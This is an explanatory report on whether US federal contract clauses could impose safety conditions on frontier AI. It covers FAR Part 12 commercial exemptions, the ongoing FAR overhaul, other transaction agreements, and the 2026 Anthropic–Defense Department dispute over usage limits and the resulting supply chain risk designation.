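# Would safety clauses in US federal contracts reach frontier AI? Commercial-product exemptions and other transaction agreements

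## What would a safety condition in a federal contract be, and where would it be written?

US federal agencies buy most of what they need, including artificial intelligence (AI), under contracts whose terms come mainly from regulation and only partly from negotiation. The central rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. Four bodies write it as the FAR Council: the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing), NASA, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a White House office whose head chairs the council. Much of the FAR consists of clauses, which are standard terms that officials must put into the contracts they sign.

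A safety condition in a federal contract is a term that makes the sale depend on how the AI developer handles risk. It could require the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, publish a framework stating when it would hold a model back, or report serious incidents promptly to the government. Such terms are attractive partly because the government is, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), "the world's largest buyer", and partly because they need no new regulator to administer them.

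Such a condition concerns the seller's conduct rather than the product. An agency may be happy with a chat assistant for drafting memos and still know nothing about how the developer tested the underlying model. There is plenty of precedent for conditions of this kind. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* page for Part 12, which covers commercial purchases, lists the clauses that belong in those contracts where they apply, including terms on child labor, human trafficking, and encouraging contractors to ban texting while driving, which have little to do with whether the delivered goods work.

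The closest parallels to an AI safety condition are in cybersecurity. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, a statement of its plans for the Fall 2025 regulatory agenda, includes two pending cybersecurity rules. FAR Case 2021-017 would require certain contractors to report cyber incidents to the government. FAR Case 2023-002 would require software suppliers to follow secure development practices and attest that they do. An AI version of the first would be an incident-reporting condition, and an AI version of the second would come close to a condition about safety frameworks. Both rules carry out Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, so the Council was still working on them more than four years later.

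The closest thing to a testing requirement is a clause on large language models that GSA issued in September 2026. Under the clause, the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This right lets the government inspect what it has bought, but doesn't require the developer to test a model before release.

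### From statute to clause

A contract requirement usually begins when Congress passes a statute or the President signs an executive order. The FAR Council then opens a numbered case, drafts a rule, publishes it for comment in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and later issues a final version. The four bodies maintain the FAR through "periodic issuance of changes", which they collect in Federal Acquisition Circulars (Federal Register, 2025).

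The rule normally contains the text of the clause, which goes into Part 52 of the FAR, and a prescription, which is an instruction to the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign for the government) on which contracts need the clause. The prescription might cover contracts above a certain value or those for a certain kind of product. The contracting officer inserts the clause in the solicitation and the contract when the prescription requires it. For a safety condition, the prescription matters at least as much as the clause, because one line limiting where the clause applies could remove most of the effect of a demanding requirement for model testing.

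The fourth step is flow-down, the duty of the prime contractor to pass a clause on to its subcontractors. If a consultancy holds the contract and builds its service on another company's model, the clause binds the model's developer only if it flows down. The FAR Council decides this clause by clause. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Council's June 2026 proposals include tables showing which clauses belong in commercial contracts and, separately, which flow down to commercial subcontracts. To reach the developer, a safety clause might have to be listed for both.

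A proposed defense rule illustrates the whole chain. In section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress called for wider checks on foreign ownership of defense contractors. On 7 May 2026, more than six years after the act became law, the Defense Department proposed a rule to carry out that section in the DFARS, its supplement to the FAR. (GSA's supplement is the GSAR.) Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the rule would cover contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, at any tier, and that a company without an eligible status in the government's industrial security database could not receive a covered award. Comments closed on 6 July.

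A strong AI safety condition would look roughly like that, with a statute behind it, a bar on awards to firms that do not comply, and duties that extend down the supply chain. But the proposal generally excludes commercial products and services unless a designated senior official makes a specified finding of national security risk.

### Who has to want it

The starting point of the chain affects how long a clause lasts. The *FAR Overhaul* page gives a source for every clause on its commercial list. Counting variants of the same clause once, several dozen rest on statutes, seven on executive orders, and six on other sources. A clause that the FAR Council adopted on its own judgment would be one of the few on the list without a statute or executive order behind it.

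Executive orders are quicker to make than statutes, but a later President can undo them. Executive Order 11246, on equal employment opportunity, governed federal contractors from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the FAR Council is now removing the regulations that implemented it. The clause list already includes a newer clause, on "DEI discrimination", which also rests on an executive order. An AI safety condition that began as an executive order could be removed in the same way.

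A safety clause that no statute or executive order requires would face regular review. Executive Order 14275, which President Trump signed in April 2025, calls for FAR requirements without a statutory basis to expire after five years. According to Wiley, under the mechanism the FAR Council proposed in June 2026, the Council would periodically ask the public whether such clauses should lapse. OMB puts the interval at no more than four years. The clauses would stay in force until a rulemaking removed them. A discretionary safety clause could therefore survive, but its supporters would have to defend it at each review before a council instructed to cut requirements.

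An agency can also skip most of the chain by using a deviation, which is an approved departure from the FAR or from a supplement. A class deviation covers a whole group of contracts at once and takes effect without the notice-and-comment process that a rule needs. GSA had proposed a rule for its language-model clause and gone through two rounds of public comment, but then decided to issue the clause as a class deviation first. It issued the text on 28 September and applied it to new solicitations from 19 October, with the formal rulemaking still separate, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). That took three weeks, compared with six years for section 847. But GSA can withdraw the clause just as easily, and other agencies do not have to include it in their own contracts.

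A safety condition can also be written as a prohibition on the agency. Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, for instance, forbids executive agencies to buy certain semiconductor products from 23 December 2027. Such prohibitions can cover purchases that have no written clauses. Under the text on the *FAR Overhaul* page, these include micro-purchases, which are very small purchases that officials make mainly with a government charge card. The security prohibitions in Part 40 of the FAR still apply to them, because they restrict what the official may buy and do not depend on anything the seller has signed. A law against buying models from developers without a safety framework could work in a similar way. It would be blunter than a contract clause, because the government could do little beyond refusing to buy.

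### Why a clause might miss frontier AI

A clause applies only to contracts that must include it, which is a difficulty for AI because frontier models are mostly products that companies already sell to businesses and the public, and the FAR treats such goods as commercial products. FAR Part 12 requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs. It overrides other parts of the FAR where they conflict, and it refers to lists of procurement laws that do not apply to commercial purchases. The policy is that the government should buy ordinary goods on roughly ordinary terms, because special terms raise prices and deter sellers.

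Part 12 also generally bars agencies from requiring software vendors to hand over technical information that the vendors do not customarily give the public. A clause requiring unpublished test results could conflict with this rule, unless a statute or other authority overrode it. Requiring a published framework would be less of a problem, because the vendor already makes it public.

The Defense Department can also buy through other transaction agreements, which are binding but are not procurement contracts. The FAR does not govern these agreements, so no FAR clause enters them automatically. The department's negotiators can still include a safety term if they want one and can get the developer to accept it, but the FAR Council cannot require one.

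A safety condition written into Part 52 of the FAR, the obvious place for one, could therefore be missing from the agreements under which agencies use the most capable models, even if it were strongly worded and had gone through every step of the chain. The trafficking and child labor clauses do reach commercial contracts, but someone with the authority would have to extend a safety clause to them, and the people now rewriting the FAR want fewer such clauses.

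### Three texts of Part 12

Executive Order 14275 began an overhaul of the entire FAR, the first in its roughly forty-year history, which makes it hard to say what Part 12 currently requires. Under the order, the FAR should keep only what statute requires or what is otherwise necessary for a few stated purposes, including to "protect economic or national security interests". Supporters of an AI safety clause would presumably rely on those words. The overhaul generally works against them, because the FAR Council expects to remove about 171,000 words and plans to exempt commercial purchases from requirements within its discretion unless it sees a specific reason to keep them.

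The Council began with model deviation text rather than rules, publishing it part by part and leaving each agency to adopt it. The text for Part 12 came out on 14 August 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* (2025). It deleted clause 52.212-5, the checklist contracting officers had used to attach statutory requirements to commercial contracts. The Commerce Department (2025) gave its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 through 53 in a single memorandum. The Defense Department then told contracting officers, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, to use the new Part 12 text from 1 February 2026 "in lieu of the text codified" in the Code of Federal Regulations. By June 2026, according to Wiley, nearly all federal agencies had adopted the model deviations.

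Formal rulemaking started only then. The FAR Council plans twelve proposed rules in three packages. The first four, published on 23 June 2026, cover 20 parts of the FAR by Wiley's count and 17 by OMB's. Four more followed on 18 September. That package includes Part 12, under FAR Case 2026-003, and comments on it closed on 19 October. In *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), Wiley names Part 12 as one of the two parts that will probably affect contractors most. The proposal keeps most of the deviation text, but would instead allow a clause in a commercial contract only if an instruction expressly permits commercial use or a deviation is approved.

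Three names keep the versions apart:

- The **codified FAR** is the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations. It is still formally on the books, and a reader who looks up Part 12 there will find wording that most contracting officers have stopped using.
- The **deviation text** is the 2025 model language, as agencies have adopted it. It governs most purchases now. The Council can also revise it without a rulemaking: in August 2025 Crowell & Moring gave the ceiling for simplified commercial purchases as $7.5 million, and the posted text now has $9 million.
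- The **proposed rule** is the version of 18 September 2026. It binds nobody yet, though it is the best guide to what the permanent text will look like.

In June, Wiley reported that final rules were widely expected to take effect before the end of 2026, which now looks optimistic. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference on 9 November that the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed". Neither a final Part 12 nor the third package of proposals seems to have appeared by then. The Defense Department's deviation stays in effect until the department rescinds it or the regulations incorporate it, so a contracting officer there who buys a frontier model as a commercial product this winter will most likely still be using the deviation text.

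## How do agencies buy frontier models, and on whose terms?

Federal agencies get frontier models in several ways, and often get the same model in more than one. They order from catalogs that GSA has negotiated in advance, or they use a model that a cloud provider or software contractor has built into its own service. The Defense Department has also signed prototype agreements outside the FAR with four developers, and by early 2026 it was making agreements for its classified networks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had sold through most of these routes before it fell out with the government in February 2026. The lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of detail about its sales public.

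### The routes and the deals

The Multiple Award Schedule is GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated commercial contracts, from which any agency can order. Under the deviation text in *FAR Overhaul*, an agency that finds a suitable commercial product on an existing government-wide contract, such as the Schedule, has to buy it there before soliciting its own offers. The terms GSA accepted for the catalog therefore recur in many orders. A law-firm note on Mondaq advises companies selling AI to the military to settle the contracting path early, because their obligations may depend on whether the sale goes through the Schedule.

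GSA also negotiates government-wide offers directly with software makers through the OneGov program. In August 2025, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov, a version of Claude for government users, to all three federal branches, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A month earlier, xAI said that every federal department and office could now get its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*.

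Much government use of frontier models goes through another company. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 national security users have had Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 Anthropic named two of them: Palantir, a software company that built Claude into its tools on classified networks, and Amazon Web Services, whose infrastructure runs Claude Gov. In these sales the agency's contract is usually with the partner, so a government clause reaches the developer only if it flows down. Internal State Department messages from February 2026, which the Northern District of California quotes, told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor.

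Some agencies give their employees access to commercial models through shared platforms, such as GSA's USAi and the Defense Department's GenAI.mil. Employees who use these platforms probably never see a license.

In 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, instead used other transaction agreements, which rest on a separate statute. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed these agreements for prototypes with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* said the structure of the company's project allows for a later production agreement. Anthropic planned to build working prototypes and fine-tune them on the department's data.

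A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement, and can be far more than it has committed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the contract database entry for the OpenAI agreement, shows that the department obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 at award, about 1 percent of the $200 million it had announced. The total obligated was still about $2 million when the entry was last modified, on 31 March 2026. By then the department had extended the end date by a year, to 15 June 2027, and raised the agreement's potential value by one dollar.

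The other three developers may have received more, and the department may also pay for OpenAI's models through other contracts. But the combined ceilings of $800 million are a poor measure of how much these companies would lose by refusing a safety condition. On the day in February 2026 that OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network, it also announced that it had raised $110 billion from investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). By then, xAI had also agreed to run its Grok chatbot on the classified cloud. The Bloomberg report doesn't give the price or the type of legal agreement for either deal.

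| Date | Deal | Vehicle and legal basis | Price or ceiling | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude Gov for national security users | Partner platforms, under the partners' own contracts | Not given | Defense Department ordered its removal in March 2026 | Northern District of California |
| June 2025 | OpenAI prototype | Other transaction agreement (10 U.S.C. 4022) | $200 million ceiling, about $2 million obligated | Open until 15 June 2027 | HigherGov |
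| July 2025 | Anthropic prototype | Other transaction agreement (10 U.S.C. 4022) | $200 million ceiling | Two-year term, but the department now excludes Claude | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | Google prototype | Other transaction agreement (10 U.S.C. 4022) | $200 million ceiling | Awarded July 2025 | Axios |
| July 2025 | xAI prototype | Other transaction agreement (10 U.S.C. 4022) | $200 million ceiling | Awarded July 2025 | Axios |
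| August 2025 | Claude Gov for all three branches | GSA government-wide agreement; FAR Part 12 applies to commercial orders | Not given | GSA suspended Claude on USAi in February 2026; a court held this unlawful in August | Northern District of California |
| By February 2026 | xAI on the classified cloud | Not given | Not given | Agreed by 28 February 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| February 2026 | OpenAI on the classified network | Not given | Not given | Agreed 27 February 2026 | Bloomberg Government |

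Accounts differ on whether the Defense Department formally ended its agreement with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department canceled its contracts after notifying the company of the designation on 4 March 2026. But government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and the judge attributed this to a preliminary injunction she had issued. Either way, the department has stopped treating Anthropic as a supplier for most purposes.

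### How a vendor's terms enter a purchase

Agencies must acquire commercial software much as businesses usually do, under the license that the vendor customarily offers to the public, to the extent that the license is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. This rule is in FAR 12.212 in the codified text and 12.107 in the deviation text. Under the deviation text, the government should have only the rights in the license attached to the contract. Agencies generally must not require a vendor to grant further rights to use the software unless both sides agree.

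FAR 52.212-4, which contains the standard terms for commercial contracts, ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict. In the codified version, the list of what the agency is buying comes first. A few protected paragraphs come second, including those on payment, disputes and unauthorized obligations, followed by the clauses that implement statutes and executive orders. Addenda, which expressly include software licenses, rank below these but above the remaining standard paragraphs. A license could therefore override the standard warranty paragraph, for example, but not a statutory ban on certain suppliers.

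Vendors' licenses often require customers to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses if somebody sues. A federal official generally can't make such an open-ended promise, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The paragraph on unauthorized obligations makes an indemnity that would break the act unenforceable against the government, even if an employee clicked "I agree".

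A limit on how the customer uses the software is different because it creates no open-ended debt. Suppose an agency orders an AI assistant whose license requires customers to follow the developer's usage policy, which forbids using the model to track people without their consent. The contracting officer attaches the license to the contract as an addendum. This makes the usage policy part of a federal contract, unless the agency negotiates the policy away or it conflicts with federal law or a higher-ranking term. The limit then applies even though no official wrote it, and no FAR clause has to mention it.

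This gives the developer only limited control. The disputes paragraph, which outranks the license, requires a contractor to keep performing while the parties resolve a dispute, so a developer selling directly to an agency can't cut off access as soon as it alleges a breach. Developers also change their policies, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it began allowing military uses it had initially prohibited, according to Bloomberg Government. Whether a revised policy binds an existing customer depends on how the contract refers to it.

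The developer may not know about a breach. The Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has some of these, but its monitoring can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the risk scores it records. The court called the usage policy for defense work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

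A model's training can restrict how a customer uses it, even if no contract term does. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Officials later cited the episode in court as evidence against the company, but the judge found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

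The license rule is part of the FAR, which does not govern the Defense Department's prototype agreements. The parties can still negotiate usage policies into them. In June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that every use under the company's new agreement had to be consistent with its policies, which then prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

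Anthropic had accepted much looser terms for defense work than for the public. By January 2026 the department's platform partners had agreed to a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while these terms were in force.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful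 use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake would have grave consequences. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

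The department's main argument was about who gets to decide. According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a problem during a military operation, although the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

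The department has a good case even if Anthropic's worries were reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Elected governments, rather than suppliers, are normally responsible for deciding how to fight wars. But if Anthropic is right that surveillance law has gaps, a promise to stay within the law would leave those gaps open.

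The two sides came fairly close to an agreement. In the last week of February, the department offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government. Anthropic thought the wording would still let the department set the restrictions aside when it considered this necessary.

### From refusal to exclusion

At the 24 February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense business, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Northern District of California later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act implied that the company was essential to national security, while the designation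 implied that it was a danger.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day, and other agencies followed.

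The formal decisions came on 3 March under two statutes. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the department can exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) defines the risk more broadly, covering manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

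Michael's four-page memorandum is the main statement of the department's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during operations, that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the questioning to Palantir and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

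The day after the formal decisions, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. That seems inconsistent with calling the company an unacceptable threat. But the department may still have had a real concern about the terms, since new terms might have resolved it.

### What OpenAI and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI added that the contract would be consistent with the company's limits on surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The company also said it disagreed with Anthropic's designation, and Altman asked the department to offer every AI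 company the same terms.

OpenAI appeared to have obtained what Anthropic could not, but Bloomberg Government noted that Altman's commitment on the use of force stopped short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. The commitment was close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the contract only restates that policy, the department gave up little by agreeing to it. In an internal memorandum that the press later published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

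OpenAI responded that it did not depend on a usage policy alone. For classified work, its models would run only on cloud networks, where a system is easier to control or cut off than on equipment in the field. Company staff with security clearances would work alongside government personnel, and OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety measures. These arrangements could make a limit more enforceable than the one in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had no way to monitor. How much they restrain the department depends on contract wording and practice that the announcements leave unclear.

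Less is known about xAI's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This suggests that the other developers were more willing to accept the department's language, but it isn't evidence that they all signed the same clause.

### Two courts and the position now

Anthropic sued in California over the 10 U.S.C. 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February, and separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears FASCSA challenges. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company due process and that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

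The evidence about technical access was important in Lin's decision. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the department would not use a new version until it had passed security testing and independent evaluation. By the time she ruled, the government had largely dropped its claim about remote interference and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a compromised new version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and she left agencies free to end their contracts with the company lawfully.

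The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the designation did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the department would need new versions, so the majority thought it reasonable to fear that training might block functions the department needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

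Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took the statute's references to sabotage and malicious functions to mean that "manipulate" involves deception, and thought that openly enforcing a limit on use did not qualify. Her reading seems to fit Anthropic's conduct better, since the company told the department exactly what it would not allow. The majority answered that a system that won't do what the military needs is a risk even if the supplier is honest about it.

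The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California injunction still applies to the broader orders. Mondaq reports that contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they don't use them, until a defense contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) still warns of legal risk and disruption for contractors that rely on Claude.

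In September the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). However, news reports in the California court record indicate that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, around April 2026, during the dispute.

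On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest the September ruling may not be final.

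Neither side has softened in public. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The prohibitions he described are broader than the two restrictions in the California record. He may have been describing an earlier version of the terms, or how he expects the restrictions to work in practice.

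### When the vendor's terms are the safety limit

Government clauses may not always make AI purchases safer than vendor terms would. In this dispute, Anthropic's terms contained two safety limits, and the government wanted a clause that would remove them. A procurement rule that favors the vendor's ordinary license can therefore block a government demand for incident reports, but it can also protect a developer's ban on certain dangerous uses.

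The "any lawful use" provision is itself a government term that officials want to put into purchases of commercial AI. If it became easier for agencies to override commercial licenses with safety conditions, future officials would probably use the same power to impose terms like this one. A safety clause could reduce the problem by stating that it adds duties for the developer and leaves the vendor's own limits on use in place, though a later administration could rewrite it.

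A usage policy is a poor substitute for a safety condition because it restricts what the customer does with a model but does not require the developer to test the model or report incidents. A company could ban every military use and still release a model without serious testing.

The license rule's wording against requiring a vendor to grant extra rights helps a developer refuse new terms, but an agency can still decide that a license with the developer's limits doesn't meet its needs and buy from someone else. Both sides in the California case accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. Neither court decided the dispute on this rule, so it remains unclear how far a department can go in making "any lawful use" a standard condition of commercial purchases.

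Competition weakens the protection further. The department reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of excluding Anthropic, so if only one developer insists on a limit, the department may give the work to another. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that refuses can also lose more than the contract in question, because the department may bar contractors from using that company's products in their defense work. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

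## Which laws do not apply to commercial purchases?

A statute is the most durable basis for a safety condition, but by default a new procurement law goes on the inapplicability list, which names the procurement laws that do not apply to commercial purchases.

Congress created this list in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, enacted on 13 October 1994. The act also set a default for future laws, because Congress keeps passing new special rules and exempting commercial sellers only from the existing ones would have been a temporary fix. This part of the act is now section 1906 of title 41 of the U.S. Code.

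Suppose, for example, that Congress passes a Model Testing Act in 2027. The act forbids agencies from buying an AI system unless its developer has tested it for dangerous capabilities and certified that it did so. It extends these duties to subcontractors, but contains no penalties and doesn't mention commercial products.

### A civilian agency buys from the developer

Suppose the Agriculture Department orders a chat assistant for its staff directly from the model's developer. Section 1906 covers a law if Congress enacted it after 13 October 1994 and the FAR Council determines that it sets "policies, procedures, requirements, or restrictions" for federal procurement. The testing act meets both conditions. Although it is written as a ban on agency purchases, section 1906 still covers it because the section includes restrictions as well as requirements.

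Section 1906 wouldn't cover a law that required every large AI developer to test its models, because that law would regulate an industry rather than federal procurement. Developers would have to comply whether or not they sold to the government.

A covered law must go on the list unless the FAR Council determines in writing that exempting commercial contracts "would not be in the best interest of the Federal Government". Congress can also keep a law off the list by writing criminal or civil penalties into it or by having it refer expressly to section 1906.

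Section 1906 sets no minimum penalty, so even a modest fine for false certification might be enough to keep the testing act applicable to commercial purchases. The drafters would have to place the fine carefully, because the exception applies to a "provision of law" that provides for penalties, and it is unclear whether a fine in one part of an act would keep a testing requirement in another part applicable.

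An express reference is safer, but it must cite section 1906 specifically and provide that the law applies to commercial contracts notwithstanding that section. Phrases such as "all contracts" or "notwithstanding any other provision of law" aren't enough. Because one Congress can't bind a later one, a court might still enforce a law that plainly covered commercial products without citing the section. Drafters would be unwise to count on that.

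The testing act has no penalties and does not refer to the exemption for commercial purchases, so the FAR Council rather than Congress would decide whether this AI safety law covered commercial AI, which is most of the AI that agencies buy. The Council consists of four executive-branch bodies.

If the Council did nothing, the testing act would continue to apply, because section 1906 exempts commercial purchases only from laws on the list. That inaction probably wouldn't last, because a developer that disliked the act could force a decision. Anyone can petition the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who chairs the Council, to add a missing law. The Administrator must then add it unless the Council makes a written determination within 60 days of receiving the petition.

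If the act went on the list, it would still apply to AI that didn't count as commercial, such as a system a contractor wrote from scratch for one agency. A law that Congress passed with frontier models in mind could then mainly cover much less capable custom software.

The Council can also exempt commercial sellers from only part of a law. The government's web page *Inapplicable Laws* refers to "certain requirements of laws" as well as whole laws. One entry exempts small purchases from only the certification requirement in a statute on arms control violations. Similarly, the Council might keep the ban on untested models but drop the developer's certificate. The Agriculture Department would then have to find another way to learn whether the developer had done the tests.

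The list covers only laws that Congress enacted, so it doesn't include requirements that rest on an executive order. A President who ordered the FAR Council to put a testing clause in commercial contracts could therefore achieve more, at least for a few years, than a Congress that passed a testing requirement without mentioning commercial contracts.

The overhaul has created some doubt about where the list has to be. Section 1906 requires the FAR to include it, and the codified FAR does so in Part 12. The deviation text in *FAR Overhaul* refers contracting officers to the web page instead. Someone who wanted a newly listed law to apply could argue that its exemption has no effect because a web page is not part of the regulation. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

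Keeping a law off the list also doesn't put a clause into a contract. The testing act's ban would bind the Agriculture Department even without a clause. But if Congress wanted the contract to impose a duty on the developer, such as reporting new test results, the Council would still have to write a clause and prescribe it for commercial purchases.

### Off-the-shelf products and small orders

In 41 U.S.C. 1907, Congress later created a separate list for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. COTS items are commercial products that companies sell in substantial quantities and offer to the government without modification. Because they are commercial products, the laws on the main list already don't apply to them. The COTS list matters for laws that are not on the main list.

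The exceptions for the COTS list are similar, but an express reference must cite section 1907. The Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy makes the written determination, rather than the whole Council. The list also has no cut-off date, so it can include laws from before 1994.

The FAR Council could decide that the testing act should cover commercial products while the Administrator makes no such decision for COTS items. The act would then cover a model that the developer had modified for the Agriculture Department, but not the standard version that it sold to everyone else. Developers would therefore have a reason to offer agencies the standard version.

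This may not matter much for frontier models, because agencies often pay for access to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. That access looks more like a commercial service than an item, and the main list covers services.

A separate list under 41 U.S.C. 1905 exempts small contracts from certain laws, including part of the Drug-Free Workplace Act. It covers contracts up to the simplified acquisition threshold, a dollar limit below which agencies can use simpler procedures. The tests for keeping a law off this list are nearly the same as in section 1906, but the FAR Council must make a separate determination or Congress must refer to section 1905. Unless one of them did so, an office that bought a few dozen subscriptions could ignore the testing act even if it applied to larger commercial contracts.

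### The developer is a subcontractor

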